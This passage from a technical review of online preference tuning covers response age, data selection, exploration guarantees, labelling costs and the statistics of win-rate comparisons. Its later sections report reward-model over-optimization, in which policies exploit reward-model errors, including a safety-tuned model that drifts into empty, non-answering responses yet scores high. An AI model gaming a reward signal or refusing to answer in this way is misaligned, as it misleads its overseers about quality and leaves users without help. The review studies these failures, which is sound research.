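- Coverage worsens in a regular way with distance from the ideal policy.
- Every batch is large enough, and training finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss in each round.

Real language models learn their features during training, and training stops well before the loss reaches its minimum. The result for fixed datasets is also a worst case, because the proof uses a starting model chosen to be particularly unhelpful.

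The paper's theorem allows responses to be quite old, even though the paper is about on-policy learning. In each round, the policy generates one large batch and trains on it until the loss reaches its minimum, so most updates use old responses. The number of rounds grows only with ln(R/ε), which is about 4 in the example. The theory therefore supports using a few large batches, though it doesn't rule out further gains from more frequent refreshes. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, the best schedule uses large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

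The paper also presents a sampler that needs only two rounds. Half of its data comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which is chosen in advance to make the pairs as informative as possible. Finding this distribution requires a calculation over all possible responses to each prompt, so the method is not practical for language models as it stands. Still, it suggests that well-chosen old data can replace some new data.

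In the paper's chat experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 32.0. Three offline passes over a fixed dataset raised it to 41.3, and three rounds with new responses raised it to 45.4. Offline training achieved about 69% of the improvement from training with new responses. In a summarization experiment, both runs started with the same data because the fixed dataset consisted of the responses from the first on-policy round. The offline policy stopped improving early and then got worse, while the on-policy one continued to improve over five rounds.

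In these experiments, however, the offline policies also trained on each pair several times. Pan's work shows that the effects of repetition can easily be mistaken for the effects of age. In one set-up, with responses 32 updates old, the reward of a method that uses importance ratios fell to zero in every run. The program had trained on the same 48 responses for the first 33 updates while the queue filled. When every update used a new batch, with the same schedule of ages, the method learned steadily and reached a reward of 0.70.

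### When responses from other models work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* that a policy's own responses can be worse training data than a fixed dataset. They trained three models for two rounds of DPO. Each round used either the policy's own new responses or the responses in UltraFeedback, which come from other models. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table shows how many points each choice added to the length-corrected AlpacaEval score.

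| Model | Previous round | Other models' responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Other models' | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Own | +2.3 | +10.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | None | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | Other models' | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Own | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | None | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | Other models' | +0.5 | −1.1 |
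| Phi-2 (2.7B) | Own | +1.5 | +1.3 |

Llama, which Meta had already tuned on preferences, always learned more from its own responses. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, did best with one round on UltraFeedback followed by one on its own responses, which raised its score from 8.1 to 33.3. Two rounds on its own responses raised it only to 19.2. Phi-2 never did better with its own responses, but its scores were so low (4% to 6%) that these differences could be noise.

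Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, a policy that rarely writes good responses needs diverse examples to learn what people prefer. In the second, it can write good responses and benefits more from high-quality examples. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama, which were better but less diverse than those in UltraFeedback. At the start, Llama's responses added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses.

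They also propose a test for deciding which data to use. A preference model compares the policy's responses with those in the dataset, and the developer trains on whichever wins more often. Zephyr's own responses won 40% of the comparisons at the start and 66% after a round of training on UltraFeedback, and the test correctly predicted the better choice both times. It failed after a round on Zephyr's own responses, when the model's responses won 58% of the comparisons but training on UltraFeedback still improved the model more.

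UltraFeedback contains other models' responses rather than Zephyr's own old ones, so this study doesn't show that old responses are better than new ones. The result fits coverage theory quite well, since a weak policy seldom generates the responses it needs to learn from, and a dataset from better models can have better coverage. To save generation time, a developer with a weak model can use an existing dataset in the first round and start generating only afterwards.

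### Which pairs make DPO converge fastest

Another line of theory suggests that the contrast within a pair can matter more for the speed of learning than its age. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyzed a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible response. They assumed rewards between 0 and 1 and, for their main results, exact gradients. For two responses y and y′, they track the error

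R(y) − R(y′) − β · [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − log( π(y′) / π_ref(y′) ) ]

which is the true difference in reward minus the difference implied by the policy.

If the developer samples both responses uniformly, the error after T updates is at most 0.588^T. A mixed sampler draws some pairs uniformly and, for the rest, combines a response whose probability has risen since the start of training with one whose probability has fallen. Its error is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five updates, the bound is 0.07 for the uniform sampler and about 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler. The DPO gradient is less sensitive to errors in pairs with a large difference in reward, and the mixed sampler compensates by choosing such pairs more often.

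In this framework, both offline DPO with responses from the reference model and ordinary on-policy DPO count as uniform sampling, so neither gets the faster rate. They differ in which responses they cover. Shi and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the optimum depends on errors for pairs with one response from the ideal policy and one from the current policy. This is a reason to sample near the current policy, even though doing so does not improve the formal rate.

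Their experiments ran for three rounds on two sets of prompts. The table shows win rates against the starting model.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model (offline) | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Training on current responses added 4.5 to 5 points over offline training, and the mixed sampler added another 0.9 to 2.4. The 0.9-point gain is well within the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, which may exaggerate all the gains.

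Pairing one response from the current policy with one from the reference model worked about as well as using two from the current policy. The reference model doesn't change, so a developer could save generation time by producing its half of the responses in a single large batch before training. The mixed sampler is less attractive for saving time because generating its contrasting pairs requires running both models for every token.

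### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would train a chat model with at least 8 billion parameters using online DPO at refresh intervals of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 updates. Each run could make 1,024 updates of 64 prompts each and use every response exactly once, so that only the age of the responses varies. The reference model should stay fixed, since updating it changes the strength of the penalty for drifting from it.

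The developer would need to test several learning rates at each interval, because Song and colleagues' results suggest that a rate suited to s = 1 may be too high for s = 64. At every update, the developer should log which batch was used and the KL divergence between the generating copy and the policy. Pan also recommends comparing runs with the same random seed. In Pan's study, one method had accidentally received the same data order in all three of its runs, and fixing this removed most of an apparent gap.

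Two further runs would separate the effect of response age from the factors that usually accompany it. One would train repeatedly on the policy's first batch to measure the effect of repetition. The other would use responses from a different model, chosen to have similar reward-model scores, to measure the effect of which model generated them.

The judges should be independent of the reward model used in training. With about 5,000 test prompts, the standard error of the difference between two win rates near 50% would be one percentage point. Several training runs per setting would show how much results vary by chance. The developer should also record GPU-hours, so that the comparison includes the time saved by using old responses.

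If drift causes the loss in quality, runs with different refresh intervals and learning rates should do about equally well when the KL divergence between the generating copy and the policy is the same. A developer could then refresh the generating copy whenever the divergence reached a set limit instead of after a fixed number of updates. If quality still fell with age at the same divergence, that would be strong evidence that current responses help for reasons other than low divergence.

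## Whether selected data beats random data

Researchers also disagree about whether selecting training data is worth the effort. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match a model trained on 200,000, partly by choosing which responses to compare. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found almost no benefit from selection over random data in online DPO, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

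Part of the disagreement comes from the word "selection", which covers three different decisions.

| Decision | What it can save | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts to answer | Generation, labels and training | Predicting which prompts are useful |
| Which pairs to use, once the responses exist | Labels and training | Extra responses to choose from |
| Which comparisons to send to people | Human labels | Extra responses to choose from |

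Selection reduces generation only when it chooses prompts, and the clearest evidence comes from GRPO on problems with checkable answers. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G responses in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, in which case the policy learns nothing from them. With eight responses and p = 0.9, this happens 43% of the time. GRESO, a method described by Gholipour and colleagues, uses each problem's past rewards to skip such groups. It made generation 2.4 times as fast with about the same quality.

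Chat has less of this obvious waste. OPTune's ranking barely beat a random choice of prompts, although DOTA and MetaAPO clearly did.

### Uncertain pairs against random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested a rule called active preference learning (APL), which works like this:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. APL keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which it estimates by averaging −log π(y|x) over the responses. High entropy means that the policy spreads its probability over many different texts.
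3. From these prompts, it takes the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, the score that DPO reads off from log( π / π_ref ).
4. A judge labels the pairs, and the policy trains on them.

The baseline used the same number of labelled pairs, drawn at random. The experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to GPT-5. The table shows some of the win rates against the starting model, with standard deviations over three runs. The judge that labelled the pairs also decided the win rates.

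| Task | Model | Judge | Random | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% ± 2.9 | 78.5% ± 5.2 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 60.9% ± 3.2 | 61.5% ± 1.7 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% ± 19.9 | 75.9% ± 20.2 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% ± 2.7 | 72.0% ± 1.9 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |
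| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7% ± 2.0 | 43.9% ± 34.1 |
| Instructions | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 42.6% ± 22.4 | 61.5% ± 7.0 |

Random selection had a higher average than APL in 17 of the 27 comparisons in the paper's result tables. The paper concludes that APL offers little or no benefit, but some of these results are less favorable to APL than that. With the three GPT-5 judges, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 53% to 58% with random pairs and 49% to 52% with APL, so APL barely improved on the starting model.

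The very large standard deviations probably come from single runs that collapsed. Each setting had three runs, so one collapse can determine which method looks better. The paper suggests that APL may prevent collapse in fragile models such as Gemma-2B, where some runs with random pairs also lost general abilities. But on instruction following with DeBERTa as judge, Llama's results were far less stable with APL than with random pairs.

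APL's rule has some weaknesses that may explain these results. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so the third step cannot rank the pairs. Later, a large gap means that the policy already strongly favors one response. If the judge prefers the same response, the policy learns little from the pair. At a gap of 2, the weight on the DPO gradient is 0.12, compared with 0.5 at a gap of zero. The rule therefore helps only if the judge often disagrees with the policy on pairs with large gaps. The entropy estimate also sums over tokens, so it favors prompts with long responses.

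On an H200 GPU, the average cycle took 180.9 seconds with APL and 8.95 seconds with random pairs. The difference comes from generating and scoring a pool of candidates, according to the paper. A more efficient implementation could probably narrow the gap, since scoring finished responses is fast. But a selection rule that needs ten times as many responses would still require about ten times as much generation.

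The authors note that they tested only one selection rule, on models of at most 7 billion parameters and with two sources of prompts. Their results are evidence against this form of uncertainty-based selection, but a rule that selects diverse pairs might do better.

### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

In online DPO, a finished reward model usually provides the labels. Asghari and colleagues instead used labels to train the reward model throughout the run, and the reward model in turn trained the policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Another reward model, based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, stood in for the human labellers.

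The reward model also estimates its own uncertainty. It has one small network that predicts the score and an ensemble of 100 others, all on top of a shared language model. Each ensemble member combines a trainable network with a fixed one with random weights. Training on labels brings the members' predictions closer together for familiar kinds of responses, while the fixed networks keep them apart for unfamiliar ones.

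For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. Each ensemble member predicts the probability that the first response in a pair would win, and the system requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. Here is an invented example with three members.

| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.0003 |
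| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.107 |

The system would choose pair C. The outcome for pair B is just as hard to predict, but the members all put the odds at about 50%, so a label would change their predictions little. APL's entropy doesn't make this distinction, because a policy can have high entropy just from spreading probability over many phrasings of the same answer. In one real example, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

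The policy learns from each response by multiplying the gradient of its log-probability by

p − 1/2 + ε

where p is the reward model's probability that the response beats the other one in its pair. The small positive constant ε is what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.05, for example, the better response gets a weight of 0.25 and the worse one −0.15, instead of 0.20 and −0.20. Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy avoided the collapse, but gave a lower win rate.

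Selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving in labels. Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that used the nudge but chose two of the 16 responses at random for labelling. It did much better than offline training, and the full method did better still. They plot the win rates of all the versions but give no figure for the saving from selection by itself.

The method also generates many more responses per label than offline training. The policy writes 16 responses to each labelled prompt and 16 to another prompt that needs no label, for a total of 32 per label, and trains on pairs from both sets. Offline training uses about four responses per label, two for the label itself and two more when the policy trains against the finished reward model. To reach the same performance, online training therefore needs about 640,000 responses (20,000 labels × 32) and offline training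 about 800,000 (200,000 labels × 4). Online training uses a tenth of the labels but only about 20% fewer responses.

Selection adds very little compute, because the version with random pairs also generates 32 responses per label, and the ensemble adds less than 5% to the reward model's parameters.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

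win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. Small errors in the fit would matter a great deal. To get from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels to a 1,000-fold gain at a million, the number of offline labels has to grow as roughly the 2.2nd power of the number of online labels. If the power were 1.9, the gain would be about 340-fold.

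The measured tenfold gain is much stronger evidence, but it too depends on simulated labels, and the same reward model that produced those labels also scored the final models. People are less consistent than a single reward model and may disagree with one another in ways it does not reproduce.

### Choosing pairs that differ in new ways

A developer can also look for informative comparisons without an ensemble, by keeping track of how the responses in past pairs differed. Let ψ be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair, where features are the same kind of description that coverage theory uses. After t comparisons, the matrix

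V = λI + ψ₁ψ₁ᵀ + … + ψ_tψ_tᵀ

records which differences the data already covers, where I is the identity matrix and λ a small constant. The uncertainty about a new pair is then proportional to √( ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ ).

Suppose there are two features, politeness and detail, and λ = 1. If 99 past pairs differed by one unit in politeness and not at all in detail, V has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The uncertainty is 0.1 for another such pair and 1 for a pair that differs only in detail, by one unit, so comparing the second pair is more informative.

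Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, use a related matrix to decide which comparisons to send to people. They assume that labels cost much more than responses, so they generate a large pool of responses and label only a few pairs. GPT-2-large wrote eight film reviews for each of 175 prompts, and they labelled one pair per prompt. Training on selected pairs led to higher rewards than training on arbitrary pairs at the same KL divergence. With Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's dialogue data, a policy trained on a selected 50% or 60% of the existing pairs had a higher win rate than one trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. Both models are old and small, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested larger ones.

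DEPO, introduced in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to online DPO. It adds a term to the training objective, rather than choosing from a pool, to keep the policy from abandoning unfamiliar kinds of responses too early. DEPO needs no extra generation because the policy still produces two responses per prompt. The table compares it with ordinary online DPO and two earlier exploration methods, XPO and POPO, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last two columns show win rates on AlpacaEval prompts, computed with the same reward model that labelled the pairs.

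| Method | AlpacaEval, round 3 | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 36.1 | 87.1% | 91.2% |
| XPO | 38.2 | 88.0% | 91.6% |
| POPO | 40.1 | 89.1% | 92.4% |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 89.5% | 92.8% |

DEPO scored 5.4 points higher than online DPO on AlpacaEval, with standard deviations of about 0.6. It also outperformed online DPO on programming problems, where test results decided which program was better. But DEPO after two rounds was behind online DPO after three, so on this evidence a developer could not use it to skip a round of generation.

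It is also unclear how much the uncertainty estimate contributes. In the practical version of DEPO, the added term for each response is

σ( β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + uncertainty )

and Zhang and colleagues scale the uncertainty to about 0.02 for a typical pair. A shift of 0.02 inside σ changes the gradient by at most about 2%. Most of the gain may therefore come from the rest of the term, which raises the probability of the sampled responses regardless of how unfamiliar they are. A run with the uncertainty set to zero would test this.

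### What the guarantees assume

Theorists measure exploration by regret, the policy's total shortfall from the best possible policy over T rounds of labelling. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

Some of the strongest results need no deliberate exploration. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that an algorithm that always acts on its current best estimate has regret that grows only as log T. The algorithm still explores because of the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the probability of every response within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under the reference model, so every response the reference model could produce still has some chance of being sampled.

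However, that factor also appears in the regret bound, and it is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The proof also requires the true preference model to belong to a known, finite set of candidates. The result supports random sampling in principle but is little help in estimating how many labels a real run would need.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training continues, and extends the result to online DPO. This version of regret counts only whether the learned reward ranks the best response first, so it doesn't measure the quality of the responses the policy samples. The proof also requires a clear gap in reward between the best response and every other one. This is a strong assumption for open-ended text, since changing one word often produces an almost equally good response.

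Deliberate exploration can backfire. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three possible responses, one good and two bad. If an earlier exploration method happens not to sample the good response at first, its estimates of how the bad responses compare with the good one are uncertain. The method then favors the bad responses because of this uncertainty, but compares them only with each other, which doesn't reduce it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy remains poor for about 11,000 rounds.

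Li and Yan's remedy is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous version. This gives a regret bound of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T for small β and avoids factors such as e^(1/β). But they prove it only for a fixed set of responses with no prompts, a much simpler setting than that of a language model.

DEPO's regret bound grows as √T, assuming the Bradley–Terry model, a finite set of candidate reward functions, and a true reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Zhang and colleagues derive a second bound for data that covers all d feature directions, with the expected ψψᵀ at least γ in each. Under their assumptions, this bound cannot be tighter than the worst case, although they present it as tighter. They limit ψ to a length of 1, so γ is at most 1/d and the exploration term √(dT/γ) is at least d√T, the worst-case rate.

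For learning reward models from human labels, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem rather than the worst case. Like the other results here, it bounds the number of labels but not the time spent on generation.

### When labels are expensive and when they are cheap

Suppose that a response costs W to generate and a label costs L. Random selection uses a responses per label, while a selective method uses b responses per label but needs k times fewer labels. If both reach the same quality, selection is cheaper when

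L + b·W < k · ( L + a·W )

The numbers in this example are invented. A run uses 10,000 random pairs, while a method that chooses one pair from 16 responses needs half as many labels. A hypothetical second method identifies the more useful half of the prompts in advance at no cost. A response costs $0.001, a human label $0.50, and a reward model's label $0.00001.

| Method | Labels | Responses | Total with human labels | Total with a reward model |
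|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 | $5,020 | $20.10 |
| Best pair of 16 responses | 5,000 | 80,000 | $2,580 | $80.05 |
| Best half of the prompts | 5,000 | 10,000 | $2,510 | $10.05 |

Choosing the best pair cuts the total cost almost in half when humans label the pairs, but quadruples it when a reward model does. It breaks even when a label costs as much as 12 responses. Training on fewer pairs also saves some computing time, but in Chen and colleagues' set-up, training on a pair takes only about 40% as long as generating it, so the saving would not make up for 60,000 extra responses. Choosing prompts in advance is cheapest with either source of labels, provided that the prediction is good enough.

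The formula also helps explain why the two main studies reach such different conclusions. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, APL did not reduce the number of labels needed, so k was about 1 or lower and the extra time would not be justified however expensive labels were. Asghari and colleagues' policy needs 32 responses per label whether or not the system selects pairs, so a and b are equal and selection is worthwhile as soon as k is noticeably above 1. Developers who already generate many responses to each prompt are in a similar position.

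### A comparison at equal cost

A convincing test would measure the resources each method needs to reach the same quality, as Gholipour and colleagues recommend. Using one model with at least 8 billion parameters, a developer could compare random pairs with pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement and with pairs chosen by feature coverage, and separately compare random prompts with selected ones. Each run should record the labels, responses and GPU-hours it used to reach a target win rate, so that other developers can calculate costs at their own prices. As in the proposed test of response age, the judges should be independent, and each method needs enough runs that one collapsed run cannot decide the result.

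The random baseline should do the same amount of work as the selective method. Gholipour and colleagues made such a comparison in mathematics with ESPO, a method that stops unpromising responses early. ESPO reached 46.3% on a set of competition problems, while stopping the same share of responses at random reached 42.4%, so it mattered which responses were stopped, not just how many.

The developer should also run every method in two settings, one where the labels train a reward model during the run and one where a finished reward model labels pairs for DPO. Asghari and colleagues succeeded in the first setting and APL failed in the second, but the two studies also used different selection rules, so the setting may not explain the difference. If ensemble disagreement beat random selection only in the first setting, its benefit would come from improving the reward model, and a developer who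 already has a good one could choose pairs at random.

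## Whether equal win rates show equal alignment

Most claims that a cheaper method matches standard online training are based on win rates. Two models can have the same win rate and still differ, either because the test has too few prompts to reveal the difference or because the judge doesn't measure what changed.

### How small a difference a test can detect

A win rate is an estimate, since another set of equally suitable prompts would give a slightly different result. For n prompts and a win rate of p, its standard error is

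√( p(1 − p) / n )

This is the source of the 1.3 points for OPTune's AlpacaEval scores. Chen and colleagues describe OPTune as comparable to full regeneration, and the two methods' scores differ by less than 1.3 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to extend the calculation to a comparison of two models. If each model answers its own random sample of n prompts, the two variances add up, and for win rates near 50% the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). By convention, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A measured gap of two percentage points reaches that threshold at about 4,800 prompts per model. With that many prompts, the test would still miss a true two-point gap half the time, because the measured gap falls below two points as often as above. To detect it 80% of the time, a developer needs about 9,800 prompts per model.

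In practice, both models usually answer the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for both, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes this shared variation:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) computed the left-hand side for more than 100,000 pairs of models. As a rule of thumb, it was about equal to the variance of a single model's score, which is half of what independent samples would give. Much of the remaining variance comes from randomness in the answers, which a developer can reduce by averaging over several answers to each prompt. On Math500, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half of that from sampling answers. The last row of the table assumes exactly half.

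| Comparison of two models near 50% | Variance per prompt | Prompts for a 50% chance of detecting a two-point gap | Prompts for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 0.50 | 4,800 | 9,800 |
| Same prompts | 0.25 | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| Same prompts, ten answers to each | 0.07 | 670 | 1,370 |

Wang studied only tests with correct answers, so the savings could be different for win rates.

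These numbers are enough to compare two finished models. Comparing two training methods also requires accounting for variation between training runs, which extra prompts do not reduce. Suppose repeated runs of each method vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run per method, this variation alone gives the difference a standard error of 2.8 points, so no number of prompts could establish a two-point gap. With eight runs per method, the standard error falls to 1 point. The assumed 2 points are realistic, since in *Random Is Hard to Beat* the standard deviation of the win rate over three runs was often between 1 and 5 points, and it exceeded 30 when a run collapsed.

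### Two published claims of parity

A non-significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equal, because a small test rarely finds a significant difference. An equivalence test is more suitable. The developer sets the largest acceptable difference in advance, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this design, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference appears by chance. If two models are equal, it takes about 5,400 shared prompts to have an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point difference.

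Published tests of more efficient training are much smaller. Noukhovitch and colleagues report a win rate of 57.2% for both synchronous and asynchronous chat training, without error bars. All their chat win rates are multiples of 0.2 points, which is consistent with a test set of 500 prompts. If so, each win rate has a standard error of 2.2 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference has about the same standard error, so the asynchronous model could plausibly be up to 4.3 points better or worse. The exact tie is partly luck, since two equally good models would tie exactly only about 4% of the time.

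The result is still informative, because the starting supervised model had a win rate of only 31.8%. Even if asynchronous training lowered the final win rate by 4.3 points, it would keep 83% of the improvement over that model.

The same reasoning applies to the semi-online runs of Lanchantin and colleagues. With GPT-4-1106 as judge, the model trained at s = 10 scored 81.6 on AlpacaEval and the fully online model scored 83.1, each with a standard error of 1.0. If the two scores are treated as independent, the semi-online model could be from 4.3 points worse to 1.3 points better. With GPT-4o as judge, the range is from 6.1 points worse to 2.7 points better. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would probably narrow both ranges. The fully online model improved on the starting model by 56 points with GPT-4-1106 as judge and by 31 with GPT-4o, so even at the bottom of each range the semi-online model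 kept at least four-fifths of the improvement.

In both studies, the cheaper method kept most of the benefit of preference tuning, but a loss of several points remains possible. The real uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest because they omit variation between training runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites Solomon Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that held here, the ranges should be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. Comparisons outside preference tuning have the same problem. *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models on a public leaderboard were not statistically significant.

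### What a win rate leaves out

Testing on more prompts would not help if the win rate measures the wrong thing. Because the win rate is an average, gains on some prompts can cancel losses on others. If a model trained on cheaper data has a win rate one percentage point higher on 90% of prompts but nine points lower on the 10% that ask for medical advice, its overall win rate stays the same.

Training can also damage abilities that the win rate does not measure. *Random Is Hard to Beat* measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks alongside the win rate against the supervised starting model. According to the paper, policies trained for harmlessness with the weak DeBERTa reward model often reached win rates above 90% while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

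The averages in the paper's result tables do not show a high win rate together with a collapse in accuracy. The closest case is Qwen3-1.7B trained on random pairs, which had a win rate of 97.9% and lost 5.3 points of accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.5 points, but its average win rate was only 73.7%. Since a win rate cannot exceed 100%, the spread of the three Llama runs implies that one had a win rate of about 29% and the other two were above 90%. If the run with the low win rate also lost the most accuracy, the collapse was visible in the win rate.

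Better judges mostly prevented these losses. On harmlessness with Skywork or GPT-5-mini as judge, average accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.2 points. On general instructions, it hardly changed with any of the three GPT-5 judges. With Skywork on general instructions, however, five of the six averages fell by 9 to 10 points, and the win rate was a poor indicator of these losses. For Gemma-2B trained on random pairs, the reported average and spread imply that all three runs had win rates between 49% and 57% against the model before training. Yet at least one of them must have lost 19 points of accuracy or more.

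The paper includes examples of such damage. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with DeBERTa replied with a remark about an election. A Gemma-2B model trained with Beaver, a reward model for safety, stopped answering. Its average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 updates, and after 500 updates all 16 sampled responses were empty. Its win rate was above 70%. An empty response contains nothing harmful, so a judge that mainly checks for harm can prefer it to a real answer.

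Lanchantin and colleagues found milder side effects. On chat prompts, responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model scored longer responses higher. They partly corrected for this by choosing the version of the model with the highest reward relative to length. Responses from Noukhovitch and colleagues' chat models also grew longer, from 198 tokens per response to 286 with synchronous training and 291 with asynchronous training, while the human-written answers averaged 180.

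On mathematics, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution fell sharply in all the online and semi-online runs, as the model put most of its probability on fewer tokens. Adding a term to the loss to keep entropy high did not reliably solve this. Lanchantin and colleagues found no such fall in offline training, but they may have missed it because they measured entropy on responses the offline policy had not written. Entropy fell less on chat.

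The most serious side effect was on skills outside the training data. The table shows results for models trained with fully online DPO on mathematics, chat or both. GPT-4o was the judge for the last two columns.

| Training data | Math500 | AMC23 (competition mathematics) | AlpacaEval (length-corrected) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
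| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score, but Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. The model with the highest AlpacaEval score, trained on mathematics and then on chat, was the worst at mathematics. It scored 78.8 on AlpacaEval, against 43.5 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but solved only half as many Math500 problems. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided the drop in Math500 accuracy.

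Lanchantin and colleagues did not report mathematics scores for their semi-online chat models, so it is unknown whether a longer refresh interval makes this loss larger or smaller. The effect cannot be inferred from the similar AlpacaEval scores at s = 1 and s = 10.

### Over-optimization over repeated rounds

Some of these failures are cases of over-optimization, where the reward model's scores keep rising but the responses stop improving. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Noukhovitch and colleagues later used their set-up for the summarization runs, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges and a smaller one is used for training. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), both scores rise at first, but the gold score often falls later. Larger reward models and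 more training data reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

Over many rounds of online preference tuning, the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Retraining the reward model between rounds should help, because it is then trained on the kind of responses the policy currently generates. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. They trained a new reward model on the labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

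Over-optimization shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. The best results came from training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence.

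Starting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover once they had over-optimized, even with a newly trained reward model. Starting from a mixture of the previous policy's weights and its earlier ones helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

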